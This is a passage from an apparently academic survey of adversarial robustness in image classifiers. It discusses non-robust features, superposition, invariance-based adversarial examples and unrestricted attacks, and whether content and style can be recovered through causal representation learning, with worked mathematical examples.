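Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful at all. A meaningless pattern planted in the training data can also predict a label, so they require a truly useful feature to help under several learning methods. Besides ordinary supervised training, they used three methods that learn without labels:

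- Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion training removes noise from an image.

They built two new training sets with Ilyas and colleagues' procedure, one containing robust features and one containing non-robust features. After training with each method, they fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representation and tested it on ordinary images. Its accuracy, divided by the accuracy that the same method reaches with the original training images, is the feature's relative usefulness. These are some of the results on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes:

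| Learning method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of learning.

The comparison is not entirely fair. An image in the non-robust training set looks mostly like an unrelated photograph, and only a faint pattern in it goes with its label. Training without labels does little to preserve that pattern. In the cat and dog example, the first measurement has 400 times the variance of the second, so a method that had to rebuild the image from a single number would keep the first, even though both predict the label equally well. The results show that learning methods differ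 in which patterns they pick up. A pattern that some methods miss can still predict the label, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful".

The transfer results are harder to dismiss. Attacks transferred well between three architectures with supervised training, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. So the data alone do not determine which fragile features a network learns. This is also a problem for causal accounts, because a spurious link between style and label in the photographs does not explain why networks that learned from the same photographs have different weaknesses.

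Li, Wang and colleagues also retested the companion experiment, in which ordinary training on robust features alone seemed to produce a robust network. At a limit of 4/255, half the usual one, they give an example with 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack. With contrastive learning, accuracy was 0.23%. Removing fragile features from the training data therefore does much less for robustness than the original experiment suggested. This weakens Engstrom and colleagues' use of the robust training set as evidence against blaming any particular part of the training method, although they had already said that they did not blame the dataset alone.

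### Too many features for the available dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability inside the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do this if few features are active at once. However, the features' directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

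An attacker can add up these overlaps. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker may raise each feature by 0.1. Raising the target directly adds only 0.1 to its activation, but raising the other 100 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where they arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Changing how often features are active also changes the data, which complicates the first result, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the effect look smaller.

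*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this with non-robust features. Elimadi gave 30 of the 100 features a large amplitude and 70 a small one, and found that adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 small-amplitude features. The amplitudes differed by a factor of 30, so the result shows what happens in a clear-cut case rather than in photographs.

Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-sized image classifier. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into separate features, on versions of the classifier ResNet-18. The autoencoders could more easily reconstruct the activity of adversarially trained versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition, though it could also mean that those versions keep less detail. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in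 the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct label.

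PGD found perturbations very close to those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the inputs had forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement of features. Gorton and Lewis need this kind of similarity to explain the relabelling experiment, because perturbations that exploit one network's overlaps should teach a new network little unless its overlaps are similar.

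The task is a problem for both sides. It has no style variable, and the uncorrelated version has no confounder either, but the networks are still vulnerable. The input also determines the label, so the networks predict effect from cause, the direction in which Schölkopf expected adversarial examples to be harder to find. The task is a problem for Ilyas and colleagues because the data contain a robust feature, the total evidence for each class, but the network lacks the capacity to represent it cleanly. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's robustness depends on how the network represents it, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

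They present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and their results on photographs support that caution. In image classifiers with a final layer of only two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Networks without a narrow layer showed strong correlations only under heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights that made them use fewer dimensions. These measurements cover only the final layer, so overlaps in earlier layers could still matter.

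## Whether a small pixel change is a change of style

Robustness tests limit the size of a pixel change, but causal accounts define style by its causal role, regardless of size. Brighter lighting that raises every colour value by a fifth of its range changes only the style, even though the increase is more than six times the usual limit of 8/255. A short pen stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 affects only a few pixels but changes the content.

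### A robust feature that is not causal

Suppose that the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and that an image has only two entries:

$$x_1 = 0.1\,Y + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = 3S$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. The style $S$ is also $+1$ or $-1$, and it matches the label 90% of the time because the two share a common cause. The first entry, $x_1$, carries a weak signal of content, and the second, $x_2$, carries a strong signal of style. One classifier outputs the sign of $x_1$, and another outputs the sign of $x_2$. An attacker may change each entry by up to 0.2.

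| Classifier uses | Ordinary images | Under attack | Style link reversed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, $x_1$ | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% |
| Style, $x_2$ | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The attack moves a typical $x_1$ from 0.1 to $-0.1$, which reverses the answer, but it moves $x_2$ only from 3 to 2.8. The last column describes a different change, in which style matches the label 10% of the time instead of 90%. This change sharply lowers the style classifier's accuracy but doesn't affect the content classifier.

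Whether a feature is causal and whether it is robust are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible. The outline of a horse is causal and hard to disturb, while a faint fur texture is causal and easy to disturb. Grass behind a cow is style, but an attacker can't remove it with a perturbation limited to 8/255. A feature like the slight camera tint in the earlier example is both style and easy to disturb, and only in this case is the weakness described by the causal account the same one that a norm-bounded attack exploits.

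The example also shows how a defence could backfire. Ordinary training would favour the content, which is almost always right, but adversarial training with a limit of 0.2 would favour the style, because no classifier can do noticeably better than 90% under this attack. With a limit of 0.04, adversarial training would favour the content again, because the content classifier would keep 99.9% accuracy under attack.

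One can object to the "nearly 0%", though, because after the attack $x_1$ looks just as it does in the other class. If the correct answer is whatever the image now shows, the content classifier was right to change its answer, and the style classifier was wrong to keep the old one.

### Invariance-based adversarial examples

Such a mistake is an *invariance-based adversarial example*, in which the true class changes but the model's answer does not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They found that networks are too sensitive to irrelevant changes and not sensitive enough to relevant ones. They could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's internal activations.

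Those changes could be of any size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, require them to stay within a limit:

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \qquad \|x^* - x\| \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{O}$ is an "oracle" that gives the true label, in practice a group of people. The altered image must also belong to some class, so a digit smeared until nobody can read it doesn't count.

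Such examples are possible whenever the measure of distance does not match people's judgments of which images are alike. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give a case from ImageNet in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Removing a tennis ball from a photograph, leaving a strawberry, took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 23.2. A barely visible perturbation that left the ball in place had a length of 24.3. They admit that the case is ambiguous, because the original photograph contained both objects. A classifier that ignores every change up to length 24.3 must also ignore the ball's removal. If it only ignores changes up to some limit below 23.2, it has no protection against the harmless perturbation.

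Both papers measured the problem on MNIST. Their automated attack takes a digit, finds the most similar training image of a different class after small rotations, shifts and other adjustments, and makes the digit more like that image, within the limit. They showed the results to 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues also altered 50 digits by hand for each limit on the change per pixel.

| Permitted change | Images to which people gave a new label |
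|---|---|
| A few pixels by any amount (26 on average) | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, altered by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, altered by hand | 88% |

The 55% appears to include every image for which a new label got the most votes. Tramèr and colleagues say that at least 70% of the raters agreed on the new label in all 55 cases, but they also list 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, for a total of 107. The 2019 paper reports 48 images at the 70% threshold, which makes the total 100. For the 0.3 limit, it reports 14 images at that threshold instead of 21.

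They then checked how often several networks gave the new label to the images that had changed class. ABS and Binary ABS are analysis-by-synthesis classifiers by Schott and colleagues.

| Network | A few pixels | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training (limit 0.3) | 56% | 0% | 16% |

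Binary ABS has about 60% robust accuracy at a limit of 0.4 by the usual measure, but it classified 8% of these images correctly. It converts each pixel to black or white, which removes most small changes, including those that change the correct label.

The comparison with the undefended network is weaker than it looks. Its 33% score at 0.3 represents seven of 21 images. The 2019 paper also had an undefended baseline, which scored 54% on the few-pixel images and 0% at 0.3, no better than the defended networks. The later paper's conclusion that every robust model does worse therefore depends on which undefended network is used for comparison. A more convincing experiment varied the adversarial training limit from 0 to 0.4. As the limit rose, the networks resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

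A network can be provably robust to small pixel changes and still make mistakes when those changes alter which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that classifies at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly and provably keeps those answers under every perturbation of size up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically altered digits, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the label people gave the altered image only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original answer even when the perturbation has changed the correct one.

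### Why robust training can favour style

A network can ignore real changes to a digit and still score well on ordinary test images only if something else predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues call this an *overly robust feature* and describe it with a model much like the two-entry example. The true class $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and

$$x_1 = z/2, \qquad x_2 = z \;\text{ with probability }\; \frac{1 + 1/k}{2}, \text{ otherwise } -z$$

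Many further entries are individually weak. In the wider world $k$ is about 100, so $x_2$ matches the class 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. But dataset builders remove unusual images, which the model represents by lowering $k$ to just above 1. At $k = 1.25$, $x_2$ matches the class 90% of the time. A perturbation of 0.99 can't flip the sign of $x_2$, while anything above 0.5 can flip $x_1$. A classifier trained to withstand large perturbations will therefore rely on $x_2$, which correlates with the class only because someone cleaned the data.

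They suggest that the number of bright pixels plays this role in MNIST. It should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, since people can write an 8 with a thin pen. But it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset, and it survives perturbations of 0.4. So adversarial training with a large perturbation limit can push a network towards spurious correlations, although CausalAdv's derivation might suggest that it always pushes the network away from them.

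Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train against both kinds of failure. Their ordinary MNIST network agreed with people on 80.0% of hand-altered digits but had 0% accuracy under PGD at 0.3. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD to 88.9% but lowered agreement on the altered digits to 57.9%. When they added 500 altered digits with labels from human raters to the adversarial training, the network reached 71.0% on altered digits and 79.0% under PGD. Each figure comes from about 100 test images, but the compromise is clear, and it depended on the human labels. When they retrained the ordinary network on labels from the attack algorithm instead, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9%.

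### How often this happens at the usual limit

A limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times 8/255, so the MNIST results may be weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks. The best evidence at 8/255 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who studied the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled their most robust network. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the image no longer clearly showed its original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had apparently made these images look like a different object, while the rest were unclear.

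The raters were three members of the research team and GPT-4, and the attacks targeted a highly robust network, which tends to produce perturbations that people can see. The team also assumed that the 7,371 attacked images the network classified correctly were still valid. On these numbers, about 7% of the test images lose their content at 8/255. That is enough to matter near the top of a leaderboard, since leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it can't explain why an ordinary network scores 0%. Most perturbations at the usual limit leave the content visible, and the larger mismatch between pixel changes and style changes lies outside that limit.

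### Large changes that keep the object

*Unrestricted* attacks drop the limit on pixel changes and try to preserve the image's meaning instead. They may recolour a wall, change the weather or redraw the background. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines a successful attack as one where people give the altered image the same label as before, the model gets it wrong, and people don't rate it as noticeably more edited than real photographs.

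Six such attacks were tested on a ResNet-50 trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet. The test images were ones that the network had originally classified correctly with high confidence. Natural Color Fool, which gives each part of a scene colours that the same kind of thing has in other photographs, caused the network to misclassify 92% of them. Shifting the hue and saturation of the whole image worked on 14%. DiffAttack, which worked on 45%, converts a photograph into an image generator's internal code, adjusts the code to mislead a classifier, and generates a new image from the result (*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, 2026).

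For most objects, colour is style, so this network's resistance to small pixel changes gave it little protection against at least one large change of style. A causal account can explain this easily, because the colour of a wall would not affect a network that used only content. A norm-bounded definition of robustness does not cover changes this large.

However, 346 raters noticed all six attacks. On a scale from $-2$ (definitely modified) to $+2$ (definitely real), real photographs averaged $+0.6$ to $+1.0$, depending on the experiment, while images from Natural Color Fool averaged $-1.7$. The subtlest attack averaged $-0.5$ and fooled the network only 8% of the time. The raters judged only whether an image looked edited, so the study doesn't confirm that the objects kept their labels. This is a concern for one attack, ACA, whose images only vaguely resembled the originals.

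Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, get closer to a deliberate intervention on style. A language model proposes edits to a photograph's background, weather, or the material and colour of its surfaces, and an image editor makes them. The attack keeps the edits that bring the classifier closest to a mistake and tries combinations of them, using at most 100 queries to the classifier per image. It succeeded more often than earlier query-based attacks on all eight ImageNet classifiers they tested, two of which were adversarially trained.

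An edit that fooled a classifier on one image often worked on other images of the same class. This fits the idea that networks link a class to its usual surroundings, though an edit that partly hides the object would also work on other images. The safeguard against such edits is weak because the same language model proposes the edits and checks that they preserve the object. Material isn't always style, since velvet and wool are ImageNet classes. In 0.9% to 6.5% of cases, the proposed edit named another ImageNet class, and Song and colleagues sensibly didn't count a prediction of that class as a success.

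*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) offers a more cautious way to score such attacks. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and counts a mistake only if the predicted class falls outside a broader category that contains the intended class. If the picture should show a beagle and the broader category is "dog", then "truck" counts as a mistake but "spaniel" doesn't. This avoids counting cases where the edit slightly changed the breed, but it misses real errors between similar classes.

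### Three repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to narrow the claim. Zhang and colleagues limit the CausalAdv account to imperceptible, norm-bounded perturbations, and Tang and colleagues consider only fragile confounders. But then cows on grass no longer illustrate the problem, because a meadow is robust style. Norm-bounded tests also no longer test causality. In the two-entry example with a limit of 0.04, both classifiers withstand the attack, so the result doesn't show which one relies on style.

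A change below the limit isn't always imperceptible. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the images within the limit into an oracle-invariant set, which keep their true label, and an oracle-sensitive set, which don't. A restricted causal claim should cover only the first set, but people have to look at the images to find its boundary. Even a change that people can't see may disturb a trace of content, such as faint fur.

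Another repair is to make the perturbation a separate variable, as CausalAdv's graph already does with $E$. A small pixel change is then neither style nor content. This is probably the most accurate way to describe someone editing an image file, and some evidence supports treating the perturbation separately. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compares ordinary adversarial examples at 16/255 with ones designed not to transfer between networks. After random alterations of the kind used in training, about 95% of the ordinary examples still fooled the network, while it classified about 86% of the non-transferring ones correctly again. The non-transferring examples seem to exploit quirks of one network rather than any feature of the data, though the paper suggests that the two kinds lie on a continuum.

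This repair loses much of the explanation. If the attack changes neither style nor content, reliance on style is no longer enough to explain why $E$ has such a large effect, and the account needs something else, such as overlapping features inside the network. The graph also keeps the content fixed however large $E$ becomes, so if someone redraws a 3 as a 5, the content variable is still 3.

The most thorough fix replaces the ball with a set of interventions, as deep CAMA's definition of a valid attack does. Suppose the attacker in the two-entry example may set $S$ to anything but can't change the content. The style classifier then falls to 0% and the content classifier stays near 100%, so causal and robust features coincide. But this is true by definition, because the attacker may now change exactly what the account calls style. The new definition also no longer covers the original puzzle,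 since the gradient-based attacks that started this research don't correspond to a change in lighting or any other named cause.

Someone must also decide which interventions to allow and check that each one preserved the content. A better measure of distance won't automate this. An ideal measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Existing measures are far from this ideal. In Fazlija and colleagues' study, a combined score from eight automatic measures ranked Natural Color Fool as the best of the six attacks, although people found its edits the most obvious. Asking people costs about £215 per attack.

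A partial version is possible when designers know some harmless changes in advance. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits they had slightly rotated and shifted before adding the worst-case perturbation. These networks agreed with people on the altered digits more often than networks with adversarial training alone, but they still did worse than an undefended network when the perturbation limit was large.

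## Whether content and style can be recovered from data

No image dataset records content and style, so a defence that relies on them has to learn them. It can succeed only if the data determine which hidden variables are which, a property called identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same data. In their example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if it is positive. The share of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, so a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 cannot be distinguished from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, however many results are collected.

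### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose that content $c$ and style $s$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance one, and that an invertible function $f$ turns them into an image, $x = f(c,s)$. Now rotate the two variables by an angle $\theta$:

$$c' = c\cos\theta - s\sin\theta, \qquad s' = c\sin\theta + s\cos\theta$$

Both new variables are normal with mean zero and variance one. They are also jointly normal with covariance $\cos\theta\sin\theta - \sin\theta\cos\theta = 0$, so they are independent. So $c'$ and $s'$ have the same distribution as $c$ and $s$. A generator that undoes the rotation and then applies $f$ produces the same images from $c'$ and $s'$, with the same probabilities, so the images give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

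The two descriptions are very different for a classifier. Suppose the label is the sign of $c$ and the rotation is 45 degrees, so that $c' = (c-s)/\sqrt2$. The signs of $c'$ and $s'$ then each match the label only 75% of the time. A learner that took $c'$ to be the content would be using an equal mixture of content and style.

If the image is a linear mixture of its causes, this problem arises only with normal distributions, which *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes as the one important exception. For example, if $c$ and $s$ are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, their values fill a square. A 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, where $s'$ must be close to zero when $c'$ is extreme. The rotated variables are dependent, so a learner that looks for independent causes can rule them out.

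Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that nonlinear mixtures always have infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes one way to construct these solutions by transforming each variable into a normally distributed one, rotating, and transforming back.

A construction that Darmois published in 1952 goes further. Suppose that an image has two measurements, brightness and contrast, and call brightness "content". Then rank each image's contrast among images of the same brightness:

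$$z = P(\text{contrast} < \text{this image's contrast} \mid \text{this image's brightness})$$

This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every level of brightness, so it is independent of brightness and could be treated as style. The same construction works starting from any other feature, so independence can't show that a proposed split into content and style is the right one.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of the result for methods meant to give each hidden cause its own variable. For any set of independent causes with a density, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution in which every new variable depends on every old one. A method trained only on images can't distinguish the original set from these alternatives.

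They note that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. To test whether existing methods do this, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some runs separated the causes well, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without access to the true causes.

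### What labels add

Labels rule out the 45-degree rotation, because $c'$ predicts them badly. They don't rule out every wrong answer. In the same example, write $c$ as its sign $Y$ times its size $|c|$, and do the same for $s$. Then swap the sizes:

$$c^* = Y\,|s|, \qquad s^* = \mathrm{sign}(s)\,|c|$$

The signs and sizes are all independent, so $c^*$ and $s^*$ are again independent and normal. The new "content" predicts the label perfectly, and the new pair still determines the image. But the size of $c^*$ comes entirely from style. (The swap jumps where $c$ or $s$ crosses zero, which a smooth generator couldn't reproduce. With a gap around zero in both variables, no images would fall at the jump.)

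The swapped pair therefore satisfies CausalDiff's training objective as well as the true pair does. Training may still favour the true split if that split is easier to learn, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

### Recovering content from altered copies

Pairs of related images provide much more information. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied data augmentation, such as crops and colour shifts. They model an image and its altered copy as

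$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$$

where $c$ and $s$ may each consist of several variables. The alteration picks some of the style variables at random and changes them, but never touches content. Unlike CausalAdv's graph, the model lets content influence style. In causal terms, the copy is a counterfactual: the image that would have resulted if someone had intervened on the style and left everything else alone.

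The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and their density is positive almost everywhere in a connected space.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old one.
- The number of content variables, $n_c$, is known.

An encoder $g$ then turns each image into $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, and training minimises

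$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g(x) - g(\tilde x)\|^2\big] - H(g(x))$$

Minimising the first term brings the encoder's outputs for the two copies closer together. The second term, the entropy $H$, favours outputs that spread evenly over the available range, which stops the encoder from giving every image the same output. By the theorem, any smooth encoder that minimises this loss satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The encoder's output therefore contains all the information about content and nothing else about the image. The content variables are recovered as a group, but $h$ may mix them with one another.

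The proof has three steps:

1. Some encoder makes the first term zero and the second as good as possible. It computes the content and rescales it to be evenly spread, using Darmois's construction. Every other minimiser must do equally well on both terms.
2. If an encoder's output depended on style anywhere, then changing the style there would separate the two copies, with positive probability. The first term would no longer be zero.
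3. The output therefore depends only on content. Because it is evenly spread, the function from content to output must be invertible.

This rules out the wrong answers from the earlier examples. If an alteration raises $s$ by 1 and leaves $c$ alone, the rotated variable $c'$ falls by 0.71, so its values for the two copies no longer match. The swapped variable $c^*$ also changes with $s$.

von Kügelgen and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. Contrastive learning, which approximates the loss above, produced representations that explained 98% to 100% of the variance in content. They explained only 7% of the variance in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when content influenced style. A representation can therefore reveal a lot about style even if it contains only content, since content itself predicts style. The number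 of dimensions also mattered. With too few, the encoder learned a mixture of the content variables, and with too many, it filled the spare ones with style. Nobody knows the right number for photographs.

### What counts as content

In this theorem, content means whatever the alterations leave unchanged, with no reference to a label, whereas elsewhere it means the hidden causes that are causally tied to the label. The two definitions agree only if the designer picks alterations that leave exactly those causes unchanged.

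von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this with Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered images that show one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, under coloured light. Some hidden variables depend on others. For instance, hares tend to match the colour of their surroundings. The table gives the scores for predicting the object's class and the background's colour from the learned representation. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among seven classes would give about 0.14.

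| How the pairs differ | Object class | Background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Renderer changes the positions | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Renderer changes the positions and colours | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background's colour but nothing about the object's class. Two crops of one image usually share a background colour, so the encoder could pair them by colour alone. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut, and the encoder learned the class perfectly. The encoder also always learned the class when the renderer changed the hidden variables directly, as the theorem assumes. Edits to the finished image fit the theorem less well. For instance, colour distortion creates combinations of colours that the renderer can't produce, and a crop can change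 several hidden variables at once.

The choice of alterations therefore decides what counts as content. In the earlier example of cat and dog photographs tinted slightly differently by two cameras, the tint would be content for an encoder trained on crops and style for one trained with strong colour distortion. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in areas such as medical imaging. If a diagnosis depends on tissue colour, colour distortion would teach the encoder to discard that information.

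### Interventions and several environments

Another way to separate the hidden variables is to collect data under different conditions. In the 45-degree rotation example, suppose a second set of images has more varied style, so that $s$ has variance 4 while $c$ still has variance 1. The covariance of $c'$ and $s'$ in this set is $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$, and their correlation is $-0.6$. A learner that requires the hidden variables to be independent in every environment can therefore reject $c'$ and $s'$. However, *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) shows that the rotation still goes undetected in environments that leave the distributions of both $c$ and $s$ unchanged.

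Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems of this kind for nonlinear mixtures. A standard proof requires that there be more environments than hidden variables and that the variables' distributions change in sufficiently different ways across environments. Even then, the simplest models recover only the square of each variable, which does not determine the label if the label is the sign of $c$.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* mentions that class labels can play the role of environments. This would be convenient for CIFAR-10, but its ten classes would provide only ten environments. CausalAdv's graph also makes style independent of the label. Style would therefore have the same distribution in every class, and the standard proof's condition would fail.

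Deliberate interventions give the most complete recovery. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) assumes that experimenters can perform two different hard interventions on each hidden variable and have data without interventions. These data determine every hidden variable, up to a rescaling of its values, and the causal graph that connects them. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each intervention targeted. However, 100 hidden variables would require 201 datasets.

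Stronger assumptions about the mixture reduce the number of interventions needed. According to their survey of earlier results, if the mixture and the causal relations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, one hard intervention per variable is enough, but one soft intervention per variable is not. A photographer could perform some of these interventions by replacing a lamp or a backdrop. Nobody knows how to intervene on faint, unnamed texture statistics, which are the features that matter most for adversarial examples.

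### What recovered content buys against an attack

The theorem about altered copies describes the encoder only on images the generator can produce. Causal3DIdent's generator has 11 hidden variables, while each image has 150,528 colour values. The possible images therefore form an 11-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and almost any pixel perturbation moves an image off that surface.

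A two-number image is enough to show the problem. Suppose that every natural image has the form $(c, 0)$, where $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the label. Compare two encoders:

$$g_1(x) = x_1, \qquad g_2(x) = x_1 + 100\,x_2$$

Both encoders recover the content of every natural image perfectly. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.02, the output of $g_1$ changes by at most 0.02, but the output of $g_2$ can fall from $+1$ to below $-1$. Because the two encoders give the same output on every natural image, no theorem about natural images can provide a reason to prefer $g_1$.

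One could add a guarantee that limits the encoder's sensitivity. If no perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can move its output by more than $L\epsilon$, for some constant $L$, then an image whose output is further than $L\epsilon$ from the decision boundary keeps its predicted class. However, this protection comes from the bound on sensitivity, so it holds whether the output represents content, style or a mixture of the two.

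Even an ideal encoder can't help if the classes are too close together. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be images of different classes, with $\|x_A - x_B\| \le 2\epsilon$, and let $m$ be the image halfway between them:

$$\|m - x_A\| = \|m - x_B\| = \tfrac12\|x_A - x_B\| \le \epsilon$$

An attacker can turn either image into $m$. A classifier gives $m$ a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two originals. So no classifier can be robust on both, even if it identifies the content of every natural image.

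The two-pixel world discussed earlier is such a case, even though a network can recover the content of its natural images exactly. The images $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$ have different labels and are 0.01 apart, which is the furthest the attacker can move an image. Each makes up a quarter of the data, and no classifier can be robust on both, so robust accuracy can't exceed 75%. The classifier that ignores the second pixel reaches 75% without recovering the content.

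Conversely, if images of different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart, giving each input the class of the closest natural image achieves perfect robustness without a causal model. The best achievable robustness therefore depends on the distances between classes, which identifiability theorems do not cover.

The content theorem's assumptions even rule out such a gap. The theorem requires a connected space of hidden variables and a continuous $f$, so the possible images also form a connected set. If every image has one label and there is more than one class, some images of different classes must be arbitrarily close together. Perfect robustness is then impossible in general, although the affected share of images could be tiny. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that real hidden variables such as object class are discrete, and expect that future work could relax the continuity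 assumption.

The same limit applies if the alterations are small perturbations and content is defined as whatever an attacker can't change. If the encoder must give an image and all its permitted perturbations exactly the same output, then two natural images within $2\epsilon$ of each other must share an output, because the image halfway between them is a permitted perturbation of both. The same is true of any two images linked by a chain of such steps. If the natural images form a connected set, every image gets the same output and no content is left. Training losses that penalise differences between an image and its adversarial copy avoid this outcome only because they don't force exact agreement.

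### When the assumptions hold only approximately

Real images will never satisfy these assumptions exactly. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) find that some identifiability results fail under even small violations. According to earlier theorems, the hidden variables can be recovered, up to a linear transformation, if the map from causes to images is piecewise linear (made of flat pieces). But piecewise linear maps can approximate any continuous map arbitrarily closely, including the maps behind wrong solutions. Although the theorem distinguishes the true map from a wrong one, there is always an allowed map almost identical to the wrong one, and no realistic amount of data would be enough to distinguish those two. The same problem affects theorems about polynomial maps.

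Buchholz and Schölkopf illustrate this with two normally distributed causes and a piecewise linear map that approximates a swirl, a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre. The swirl leaves the distribution almost unchanged. In theory, the data determine this map up to a linear transformation. But when they started an autoencoder at the correct solution, training moved it to a plain rotation, because the evidence for the true map was too weak to overcome the network's bias toward simple functions.

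Recovery is more stable if the map is a *local isometry*, which preserves small distances, so that a small change in the causes changes the image by the same amount. Let $\Theta$ measure how far the map is from this ideal. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove that one can recover independent, non-Gaussian causes with

$$\mathrm{MCC} \ge 1 - C\,\Theta^2$$

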